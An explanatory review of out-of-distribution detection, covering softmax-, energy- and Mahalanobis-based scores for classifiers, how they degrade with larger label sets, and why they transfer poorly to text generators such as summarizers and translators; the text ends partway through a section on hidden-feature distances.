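# Out-of-distribution detection for text generators, and why detectors built for classifiers do not transfer easily

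## How out-of-distribution detection works for classifiers, and what a text generator lacks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution. An input is OOD when it differs so much from that data that we can't assume the model will behave on it as it did in testing. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news summarizer that receives a cooking recipe. The program will still return something that looks like a summary. If a detector flags the recipe, the wider system can decline the request, warn the user or pass the recipe to a person.

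Researchers built most out-of-distribution detectors for classifiers, which are models that pick one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" for a photograph or "cancel a card" for a customer's message. Summarizers, translators and chatbots are conditional text generators, which write text in response to an input. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Detectors built for classifiers rely on features that generators lack, so they do not transfer easily, even though picking a token from a list is itself a classification.

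### A score and a threshold

A detector computes an OOD score a(x) for each input x and flags the input as OOD if a(x) is greater than a threshold γ. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) sets out the problem this way for translation systems and chatbots. Other papers use an equivalent score with the sign reversed, so that a low score means OOD.

Setting γ is difficult because an operator seldom has a good sample of the out-of-distribution inputs to come. The operator can instead use ordinary inputs and choose γ so that a fixed share of them passes. Darrin and colleagues let at least 80% pass when they filter translations, while Hofmann and colleagues use the more common 95%. This share determines roughly how many legitimate requests the detector will stop, which at 95% is one in twenty, however good the score is.

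Hofmann and colleagues call an input OOD when its probability density under the training distribution falls below some small number ε, but nobody knows that density for real text or images. One could train a second model to estimate it, but *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which such estimates proved unreliable for this purpose. Most practical detectors instead use values computed by the model already in use. Engineers call them plug-in or post-hoc detectors because they work on a finished model without retraining it.

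Softmax-based detectors use only the model's output scores or probabilities. Feature-based detectors use the model's internal vectors, known as hidden features or embeddings, and measure how far they are from those of a reference set of in-distribution examples. A company's API may expose some of a model's output probabilities but hides its internal vectors, so people who access the model through the API cannot run feature-based detectors on it.

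Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ in how far they are from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses a summarizer trained on BBC articles, and counts articles from other news publishers as near OOD and transcripts of casual dialogue as far OOD. For image classifiers, the terms refer to categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the examples of an unseen dog breed, which is near OOD for a model that knows other breeds, and a vehicle, which is far OOD for a model that knows animals. There is no fixed boundary between near and far, and the terms mostly help explain why one test is harder than another.

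### AUROC, and two error rates with the same name

To test a detector, researchers score a mix of inputs they regard as in-distribution and inputs they regard as OOD, then compare the scores. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

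No threshold enters this calculation. Nor does it matter which group one calls "positive", as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*: swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the AUROC where it was. (The appendix by Darrin and colleagues prints the inequality the wrong way round. This is evidently a slip, since they treat higher values as better.)

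FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, has no such symmetry. It is the error rate on the negative group when the detector handles 95% of the positive group correctly, and papers disagree about which group is positive. Hofmann and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as the positives. They set the threshold to accept 95% of these, and their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. Liu and colleagues use the same convention for images, and Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe it as standard in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (natural language processing). Darrin and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged.

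The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same detector and data. Suppose 100 in-distribution inputs have OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Of 100 OOD inputs, ninety score above 100, and the other ten score 4.5, 14.5, 24.5 and so on up to 94.5. Under the convention of Hofmann and colleagues, the threshold is 95, so the detector misses all ten low-scoring OOD inputs and FPR95 is 10%. Under that of Darrin and colleagues, the detector must also catch five of those ten, so the threshold has to drop below 54.5. The detector then flags the 46 in-distribution inputs that score 55 or more, and FPR95 is 46%. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases.

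A figure of 25% in the translation experiments therefore means that the detector wrongly flagged a quarter of the in-distribution sentences, while in the attention-pooling experiments of Hofmann and colleagues it means that the detector missed a quarter of the out-of-distribution inputs. Converting one figure into the other requires the full list of scores.

### Softmax-based scores: maximum probability and energy

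A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers called logits, f₁ to f_K, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(fₖ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability a classifier assigns to its top choice. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low MSP as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. For example, a classifier might sort news into sports, politics and business. An article with logits 9, 3 and 2 has an MSP of 0.997, and one with logits 2, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 would flag only the second.

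Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that a classifier's top probability can mislead by itself. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. Comparing probabilities between inputs was still informative. Real digits usually got even higher probabilities than the noise, so the detector separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

They tested the MSP on text too, using a model that labels each word of newspaper text with its part of speech. The MSP separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, but reached only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. They also tested a speech recognizer that outputs a sequence of sounds, so sequences were part of this research from the start, even if later researchers gave them little attention.

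A weakness of the MSP is that the softmax looks only at differences between logits. Add the same amount to every logit and the probabilities do not move. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T × log[exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)]

Here T is a constant called the temperature, which can be left at 1. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests an OOD input. In the news classifier, logits of 9, 3 and 2 have the same differences as logits of 4, −2 and −3, so both sets give an MSP of 0.997. Their energies are −9.0 and −4.0, which a threshold can easily separate. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A photograph from CIFAR-10 had an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

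The loss occurs because, at T = 1, the logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two signals partly cancel when added.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the energy score cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. The average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets. The energy score therefore helped mostly near that one threshold. Many operators would set their threshold there, but the overall improvement is smaller than the drop in wrongly accepted images suggests.

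### Feature-based scores: distance from each class

The best-known feature-based detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the center of a cloud of points, measured in units of the cloud's spread in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the vector z that a classifier computes in its last hidden layer, just before the logits. They sort the training vectors by class and compute the mean μₖ of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix S, a table that records how widely the vectors spread around their class means and in which directions, and which all classes share. This amounts to fitting one Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) per class. The OOD score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class:

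a(x) = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, and each class has a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. One class is centered at (0, 0) and the other at (20, 0). An input at (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the first center, so its squared distance in those units is 4. An input at (0, 2) is closer to that center in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away because training inputs vary little along the second coordinate, so its squared distance is 16.

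Fitting a separate Gaussian to each class matters when an input falls between the classes. A point at (10, 0) is five standard deviations from either center and scores 25. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data, ignoring the labels, is centered at (10, 0), so the same point scores 0, while a typical member of either class scores about 1. The detector would therefore rank an input that belongs to neither class as the most normal.

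Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for expecting such clusters. If each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds share one covariance, then the formula for the probability of each class given z has the same form as a softmax classifier. They also checked this in practice and found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the classifier's own softmax. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as OOD inputs, the AUROC rose from 0.899 for the MSP to 0.939 for the plain distance.

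Two additions raised it to 0.991. One shifts each input slightly toward its nearest class before scoring it, and the other combines distances from all layers of the network, using weights learned from validation samples. With 95% of ordinary images passing, the plain distance caught 54.5% of the house numbers, and the version with both additions caught 96.4%. ODIN, a tuned softmax-based method, caught 86.6%, so the distance beat it only with the additions.

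The toy example makes the role of the classes look clearer than it is. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) used the same pair of datasets but ignored the labels and fitted a single Gaussian. The AUROC was 0.939 with or without the labels. They then split the 512 directions of the feature space by how much the training data varied along them. Classification accuracy was 94.1% using only the nine directions with the most variation, and 20.5% using the other 503. Detection worked better on the 503 directions, where the per-class distance had an AUROC of 0.941, than on the nine, where it had 0.881.

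The two-coordinate example shows how both findings can hold. The input at (0, 2) still scores about 17 under the single Gaussian because it lies far from the training data in the narrow direction, which does not help tell the classes apart. A single Gaussian misses inputs that fall between clusters but catches inputs that lie off the plane containing all the clusters. The image results of Kamoi and Kobayashi show that good detection in classifiers does not always need a separate fit per class, although Darrin and colleagues call that requirement well known.

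Feature distances also work for text classifiers. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) compares detection methods for dialogue systems that must recognize a user's intent. Mahalanobis distance outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on all three datasets. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning, which draws requests with known intents into compact groups, away from the unknown ones. However, the method's performance varies between models. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this variation among image classifiers to differences in the length of the feature vectors, which break the assumption that the features form Gaussian clouds. Rescaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 models.

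### Text as a chain of classifications

A generator gives a probability to an entire output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

At every step the model computes one logit for each token in the vocabulary and applies the softmax, as a classifier does with its labels. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

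If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole output has a probability of 0.36. This product shrinks as outputs get longer, so researchers average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example, the average negative logarithm is 0.34, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 1.41. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. Ren and colleagues describe it as the generator's natural counterpart to the MSP, since both are calculated from softmax probabilities.

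Darrin and colleagues apply the classifier scores more directly, computing the MSP or the energy at each step and averaging it over the output. They call this the most naive approach and add that taking the minimum, maximum or standard deviation instead yielded nothing interesting. Hofmann and colleagues consider the MSP and energy unsuitable for summarization and translation, and test them only on an audio classifier.

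The Mahalanobis distance requires a single vector per text, but a generator has one per token. Ren and colleagues average the token vectors, which is known as mean pooling. They fit a single Gaussian to the averaged vectors of the training inputs and another to those of the reference outputs, because neither group has class labels to divide it by.

So all three scores have a version for text, but each has a problem that is milder or absent in classifiers.

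The most obvious difference is scale. Darrin and colleagues put the number of possible tokens at about 100 times the number of labels in ordinary classification. Even going from ten image classes to a hundred lowered the AUROC of the MSP from 0.95 to 0.91 when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it with photographs of scenes as OOD inputs.

A low probability is also weaker evidence of an unusual input in a text generator than in a classifier. When a classifier of animals splits its probability between "cat" and "truck", something is probably wrong with the input. But a summarizer reporting that a minister has left office could equally well write "resigned", "quit" or "stepped down". If it divides its probability evenly among them, its MSP at that step cannot exceed one third, even if it can summarize the article well. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the task itself, so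 more training data does not remove it. Hofmann and colleagues argue that summarization has a lot of it and translation less, since the source sentence constrains the words and syntax of its translation. If they are right, probability-based scores should work better on translators than on summarizers, and results from one task will not carry over to the other.

Mistakes also build up, because each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a wrong word becomes part of the input for the rest of the text. If each token had an independent 1% risk of error, a text of 50 tokens would have a 39% chance of containing at least one error. Real errors are not independent, because an early mistake makes later ones more likely. Ren and colleagues give this buildup as one reason why OOD inputs are arguably more dangerous for generators than for classifiers. The other is that a generator can produce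 any string of tokens, which leaves far more room for bad outputs than a list of labels does.

The last problem concerns clusters in the features. Darrin and colleagues plotted the hidden features of translation models and found several separate clumps in data that a single Gaussian treats as one cloud. Labels would let a detector fit each clump separately, but a sentence to be translated has no label. One could treat every token as a class or search for some other grouping, but they regard neither as workable from the outset. As in the two-coordinate example, an odd sentence could land between the clumps and look normal. Whether this happens often enough to matter has to be tested on text. On images, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that detection worked almost as well without labels.

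### Why the research stayed with classifiers

In classification, the list of known classes defines what counts as OOD. In the survey by Lang and colleagues, a model learns classes 1 to K, and everything new at test time falls into an extra class, K + 1. CLINIC150, a dataset of requests to a dialogue system, follows this pattern with 150 known intents and 1,200 queries that are OOD because they match none of those intents.

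A text generator has no such list of categories. The survey separates shifts that bring new categories from shifts in domain or style that leave the categories unchanged, and concentrates on the former. An article from an unfamiliar newspaper, or a medical leaflet given to a general translator, is a shift in domain or style. For these shifts, researchers have to decide which dataset is in-distribution and which is OOD, and they can be wrong. Ren and colleagues counted a collection of legal texts as OOD for their English–French translator, and none of their detectors did appreciably better than guessing on it. They also found that the legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did. The detectors may have failed, or the legal texts may not have differed much from the training data.

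Classification benchmarks are also easy to build. Researchers can hold back some classes of an existing dataset, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did when they trained on 15 of 20 newsgroup topics and used the other five as OOD inputs, or they can take OOD inputs from a different dataset. Only the second method also works for text generators. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with naming the field, and with making evaluation easier by reusing public datasets where earlier work often had poor or proprietary ones.

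Classifiers are also easier to score, because a label is either right or wrong and a computer can check millions of them. Judging the quality of a summary takes a person. Ren and colleagues collected human quality ratings for their summaries, and automatic measures of translation quality only approximate such judgments. This makes it harder to run the experiment that matters most to an operator, which tests whether the inputs a detector removes are the ones the generator would have handled badly.

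In 2022 Ren and colleagues described work on OOD detection as "focused primarily on classification", and Darrin and colleagues called the setting of text generation "mainly unexplored". Researchers who propose a new method have some interest in describing their area as neglected, so surveys are better evidence. Lang and colleagues surveyed the language research and sorted it by the data each method needs. They found that the category with neither class labels nor OOD examples, which is the one that suits generators, was "rarely investigated", and included it mainly for completeness.

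Four years later, in 2026, Hofmann and colleagues still describe detection designed for natural language as underexplored, and they list only a handful of earlier papers on generators, covering translation, summarization and mathematical reasoning. The OOD detection section of the survey by Yang and colleagues, which covers literature up to May 2025, describes three studies of detection with language models before turning to images, and does not discuss summarizers or translators. New work on text also still starts from a list of classes. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) corrects the Mahalanobis distance for dialogue systems that have only a few training examples per intent, such as five, and defines an OOD input as a request whose intent is not on the list.

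Yang and colleagues see a similar imbalance in related research on uncertainty, meaning how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Experiments usually use trivia questions with one short correct answer, but people often ask language models for long replies that could reasonably take many forms.

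## Image classifiers with more classes: what a larger label set does to a detector

A text generator differs from an image classifier in several ways, so when a detector fails on text, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. With image classifiers, researchers can change only the number of labels. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) did this with ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) became a much worse detector as the number of classes grew.

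### From 50 classes to 1,000

Huang and Li trained separate classifiers on random subsets of 50 to 1,000 classes, with 700 training images per class. Their OOD images came from four other collections: one of plants, two of mostly natural scenes and one of textures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the MSP wrongly accepted 17.3% of the OOD images at 50 classes and 76.9% at 1,000.

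The larger subsets had more training images in total, so a shortage of data cannot explain this. In a second version of the experiment, Huang and Li held the total at 35,000 images, which left only 35 per class at 1,000 classes, and the damage was greater. On the plants, the error rate rose by 57 percentage points between the smallest and largest subsets, compared with 42 in the first version.

Worse features are probably not the cause either. All their experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and in the main ones they retrain only its last layer. If they also retrained only the last layer here, the hidden features were identical at every class count and the problem arose in the output layer.

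Some of the increase may come from the test images. Huang and Li picked the scene categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, but their lists include "hayfield" and "sky". Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, point out that ImageNet has classes for hay and for airplanes, which turn up in pictures of the sky. A random set of 50 classes will usually contain neither, so these pictures are OOD for the small classifier but partly in-distribution for the large one. But neither overlap affects the plant images, where the error rate rose from 21.0% to 63.4%.

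### Probability spreads over similar classes

One explanation, from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), is that a long list of classes contains many that look alike, and a classifier may divide its probability among them. A photograph of a husky can get a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) because the dog might be a malamute, even though nothing about the photograph is unfamiliar.

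When Huang and Li added classes, they increased both the number of labels and the similarity between them. In a random set of 50 classes, there is only about a 5% chance that a given class's closest look-alike is also in the set, while the full set of a thousand always includes it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the largest logit instead, which they call MaxLogit. It ignores how many rivals the top class has. Suppose the top class has a logit of 7 and every other class has a logit of 0. The MSP is 0.96 with 50 classes and 0.52 with 1,000, but the largest logit is 7 in both cases. (Real classifiers partly make up for this, since training on more classes pushes the logits further apart.)

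Replacing the MSP with MaxLogit barely changed the AUROC on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes (0.901 to 0.902). The AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.872 on ImageNet-1k and from 0.760 to 0.858 on Places365, a collection of scenes. Places365 has about a third as many classes as ImageNet-1k but showed a much larger gain, so the number of classes alone does not predict how much MaxLogit improves on the MSP.

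The final version of the paper, from 2022, also tests models trained on a cleaned copy of ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 classes before cleaning. The OOD images showed species missing from that collection. Averaged over ten groups of species, the MSP had an AUROC of about 0.54 for each of three models, and MaxLogit about 0.62. On amphibians the MSP scored as low as 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The paper's table shows MaxLogit slightly behind the MSP on mammals for two of the three models, although the paper reports that MaxLogit did better on every group. The harder test also contributes to these low scores, because an unseen species is much closer to the training data than the random noise that makes up part of the ImageNet-1k test.

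Better evidence for the explanation comes from KL matching, another detector by Hendrycks and colleagues. For each class, it stores the average set of probabilities that the classifier produces when it picks that class, then measures how far a new image's probabilities are from the nearest of these templates. If huskies usually get 60% "husky" and 35% "malamute", the detector treats that split as normal. When Huang and Li tested it on ImageNet-1k, it wrongly accepted 54.3% of OOD images, against 77.0% for the MSP. Both detectors use only the softmax probabilities, so those probabilities held useful information beyond the top value. However, most of the gain came on plants and textures, and the AUROC on the two scene collections barely changed.

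The problem can occur even without look-alike classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, and the MSP raised false alarms along the edges of objects, where the model is uncertain between two labels. MaxLogit raised fewer, and they suggest this is because one label's logit rises as the other's falls, so the largest logit can stay level across the edge.

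### Grouping the classes

Huang and Li propose fixing this by splitting the long list into groups of related classes. They use eight groups, including animals, plants and artifacts, and give each its own softmax and an extra class called "others". During training, a photograph of a husky is labeled "husky" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. An in-distribution image should get a low probability of "others" in one group, and an OOD image should get a high one in all of them. The OOD score, MOS (minimum others score), is the lowest of the eight "others" probabilities.

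The table gives their averages over the four OOD collections for classifiers with all 1,000 classes.

| Detector | OOD images wrongly accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.7% | 0.62 |
| MSP | 77.0% | 0.79 |
| Energy | 71.0% | 0.83 |
| KL matching | 54.3% | 0.84 |
| MOS | 40.0% | 0.90 |

MOS was also much less sensitive to the number of classes. On the plant images, its error rate rose by less than 5 points when the number of classes increased from 50 to 1,000. Classification accuracy stayed at 75.2%. But MOS requires retraining at least the last layer, so it can't be added to an existing classifier without further training.

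Most of the improvement came from putting similar classes together, since eight random groups brought the error rate down only to 68.3%. The improvement disappeared when the classes were split too finely. The error rate was 42.3% with 36 groups and 81.4% with 789, which was worse than the plain MSP.

An "others" class can only learn from the examples it gets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a small example, a classifier for keyboards and porcupines with a third class for outliers that was trained on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there. MOS draws its "others" from a far wider range of images, but they all come from ImageNet. That may be why it did relatively badly on textures. It wrongly accepted 60.4% of them, and even the Mahalanobis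 distance did better, at 52.2%.

### When more labels help

The Mahalanobis distance came last in the table, with an AUROC of 0.46 on the plants. Hendrycks and colleagues could not get it to work with 1,000 classes, because the method inverts a covariance matrix and theirs was so close to having no inverse that the computation kept failing.

Feature-based detectors can cope with many classes. Krumpl and colleagues photographed food and other small objects in an industrial sorting machine, and tested 22 plug-in detectors on tasks with 7, 12, 29 and 324 classes. On average, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 32.3% of OOD images and the MSP 62.3%. MaxLogit had a lower AUROC than the MSP, 0.755 against 0.811, so that fix did not carry over to these tasks. These averages pool all four tasks, so they cannot isolate the effect of class count. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the reversal to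 their images, which are more uniform than ImageNet's and so give the features a more regular structure.

The way a classifier is trained also affects how well a detector works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models that had the same network design and the same 1,000 ImageNet classes but were trained in different ways, and no detector was best in every case.

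There is also direct evidence that a larger label set can make detection easier. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, trained two classifiers with 100 classes each. One had a separate class for each of 100 dog breeds, and the other had a single class for all those dogs and 99 classes of other things. The MSP's AUROC for telling unseen breeds from familiar ones was 0.74 on the first classifier and 0.51 on the second. When they relabeled the same ImageNet-1k photographs with fewer, broader classes, the best result on each OOD collection got worse.

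These results are compatible with those of Huang and Li, because finer labels can improve a network's features and also make its top probability harder to interpret. Long and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and a network trained to tell breeds apart has to learn features that distinguish them, which a detector can then use. Huang and Li started from features already learned with all 1,000 labels, so using more labels divided the probability among more classes without improving the features.

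Increasing the number of classes from two to three had no consistent effect on detection in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which tested classifiers of brain signals. The energy score did significantly better with two classes on one dataset and with three on another. On a third dataset, no detector showed a significant difference.

### One Gaussian per token

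A language model's vocabulary is far larger than any of these label sets. If we treat each token as a class and group hidden vectors by the token that comes next, the Mahalanobis detector needs one mean vector per token. For a model with 128,256 tokens and 3,072 hidden features, that is 128,256 × 3,072 ≈ 394 million numbers. This is manageable, since the model's output layer has the same dimensions.

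Storing a separate covariance matrix for each token would take about 2.4 terabytes at two bytes per entry, because each matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 ≈ 9.4 million entries and the full set has about 1.2 trillion. The standard method shares one matrix among all classes, and sharing one among all tokens would likewise leave only 9.4 million entries to store.

Rare tokens remain a problem even when the matrix is shared. Under Zipf's law, a rough rule that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the 100,000th most common token appears about once in 1.2 million tokens. A reference set of 10 million tokens would contain about eight examples. A covariance matrix of this size needs at least 3,073 examples to be invertible, and collecting that many for this token would take nearly 4 billion tokens of text.

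Even the mean is unreliable with eight examples. If the vectors are Gaussian, the squared distance from an ordinary vector to its token's true mean averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The average distance to a mean estimated from eight examples is one eighth larger, at 3,456, an increase of about five standard deviations. The detector could therefore flag an ordinary sentence for containing a rare word, unless another token's mean was closer.

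A language model also has a different ratio of classes to features than an image classifier. Long and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear classifier with k classes responds to at most k − 1 directions in its input and learns to ignore the rest, so a ten-class classifier responds to at most nine. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi, the Mahalanobis distance worked best on the 503 feature directions outside the nine with the most variation. Long and colleagues note that there may be no ignored directions when classes far outnumber features. The language model in this example has about 42 tokens, which are its classes, for every feature. Its output layer may therefore respond to every direction, and a detector could lose the evidence that ignored directions provide.

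### Tokens are not classes in the relevant sense

Suppose an engineer had enough storage and text to fit all those Gaussians. Tokens would still behave differently from classes.

An image of a dog that could be a husky or a malamute has one correct label, which a better classifier could find. But when a summarizer gives "resigned" and "quit" a probability of 0.5 each, both words are correct. The hidden vector just before the verb is the same whichever word follows, so if each word is treated as a class, the vector belongs to both classes and their Gaussians must overlap.

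Synonyms lower the MSP but not the largest logit. If one token has a logit of 20 and all the rest have 0, the MSP is nearly 1. If two tokens have a logit of 20, the MSP drops to 0.5, but the largest logit is still 20, and the energy falls only from −20.0 to −20.7, which makes the input look slightly more familiar. So a fix designed for look-alike classes can, in principle, also handle synonyms.

Text generators have no obvious equivalent of the unseen class. A photograph of a truck is OOD for a classifier of animals because none of the labels fits it. A recipe given to a news summarizer contains the same tokens as news, in unfamiliar combinations, and the vocabulary has all the words needed to summarize it. At each step some token is a good continuation, and assigning it a high probability may be justified. After "preheat the oven to 180", the word "degrees" should have a high probability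 no matter how few recipes were in the training data.

Grouping has the same problem. MOS works because an unfamiliar image can belong to "others" in every group. If we sorted the vocabulary into groups, the next token of a recipe would always belong to one of them, so "others" would never be the right answer in every group.

A Gaussian per token might still help detect unusual contexts, rather than unknown classes. For example, it could show that the hidden vector before "degrees" is unlike the vectors that came before "degrees" in the training text. This would require each token's vectors to form a reasonably compact cloud, which they may not do for a word like "the", since it can follow almost anything.

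## A news summarizer given other texts: word probabilities against hidden features

In 2022, Ren and colleagues took a summarizer trained on BBC articles, gave it texts ranging from CNN reports to chat logs, and tested which detectors could tell them from BBC articles. Scores computed from word probabilities ranked CNN articles as more familiar than BBC ones. Scores computed from hidden features distinguished the texts much better, but the score that separated them best did not predict well which summaries were bad.

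### The models and the test texts

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the summarizer PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with summaries that are typically one sentence long. The near-OOD test sets were two other news collections, CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, the latter drawn from 38 publications. The far-OOD sets were Reddit TIFU, which contains informal personal stories, and ForumSum and SAMSum, which contain casual conversations.

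To check this division, they measured how many word sequences, from one to four words long, each test set shares with the BBC training data. On a scale where identical collections score 100, unseen BBC articles scored 7.3, CNN/DailyMail 6.2 and Newsroom 5.3. The Reddit stories scored 2.8 and SAMSum 1.2.

The second model translates English into French. Ren and colleagues trained it on data from WMT15, a translation competition held in 2015. They tested it on news articles from 2014, two sets of online comments about the news, Reddit comments, and five specialist collections: law, medicine, information technology, the Koran and subtitles.

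### Word probabilities averaged over the summary

Ren and colleagues averaged the classifier scores, MSP and energy, over the tokens of each summary and compared the averages with perplexity.

They also tried a method that uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and normally runs only during training. If dropout stays on while the model writes, each attempt gives a slightly different summary. The OOD score is the average perplexity of ten attempts, so the method takes ten times as long.

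The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity with dropout, ten runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Mean MSP | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Mean energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |

On CNN/DailyMail, none of the four did better than guessing. The mean MSP did much worse, scoring the BBC article as more unusual than the CNN/DailyMail one in about two out of three pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would raise its AUROC there to 0.657 but lower it on SAMSum to 0.174.

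The results on far OOD are much better, particularly for energy, whose AUROC of 0.981 on SAMSum is almost as good as that of the plain distance between hidden features. Word probabilities can therefore show that a summarizer has received a chat log instead of a news article, but not that it has received an article from a different newspaper.

### Why an unfamiliar text can have a low perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable the output is given the input. An unfamiliar input can have a very predictable output, most clearly when the model copies text from the input.

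Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, studied copying in PEGASUS and another summarizer, BART. PEGASUS chooses each token from a vocabulary of 96,103. At each step, the researchers measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. They then checked whether each pair of adjacent words in the summary appeared in the article.

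For models trained on CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy was 0.95 for word pairs found in the article and 2.27 for new pairs. Those values are equivalent to choosing among about 2.6 and 9.7 equally likely tokens. For models trained on XSum, the medians were 1.20 and 1.75, and new pairs were much more common. BBC-style summaries, like those in XSum, rephrase the article, so their perplexity is fairly high even when the article is familiar, and higher than that of summaries that repeat the article's own sentences.

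Xu and colleagues tested each model on the kind of article it was trained on, so their figures do not show directly what a BBC-trained summarizer does with a CNN article. Ren and colleagues give some examples that suggest it copies. Given a report about a Scottish football manager, PEGASUS copied word for word a photo caption from the middle of the article. Given a report about Bayern Munich, it copied two captions, including the word "(right)", which marked a position in the photograph. Ren and colleagues chose these examples partly for their low perplexity, so they cannot show how common copying was.

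Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained ten English–German translation models and gave them French sentences. These models also often copied their input into the output with high confidence. Scores based on the overall uncertainty of the ten models had AUROCs of 0.19 to 0.27, which means that French sentences usually received lower uncertainty scores than English ones.

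Malinin and Gales had more success with a score that measures how much the ten models disagree. It reached 0.81 on the French sentences. Two models can each be confident while giving different probabilities to the same output, and that disagreement is evidence that the training data did not determine what the probabilities should be. But an operator has to train and run several models to measure it.

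### Distance from the training texts

PEGASUS has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Ren and colleagues applied mean pooling to the last layer of each, which gave one input vector and one output vector per text. They fitted one Gaussian to the input vectors of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the output vectors of the reference summaries. The OOD score of a new text is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the center of one of these Gaussians. The input distance can be computed before the model generates a summary, which can save the computation of generating one, while the output distance can be computed only afterward.

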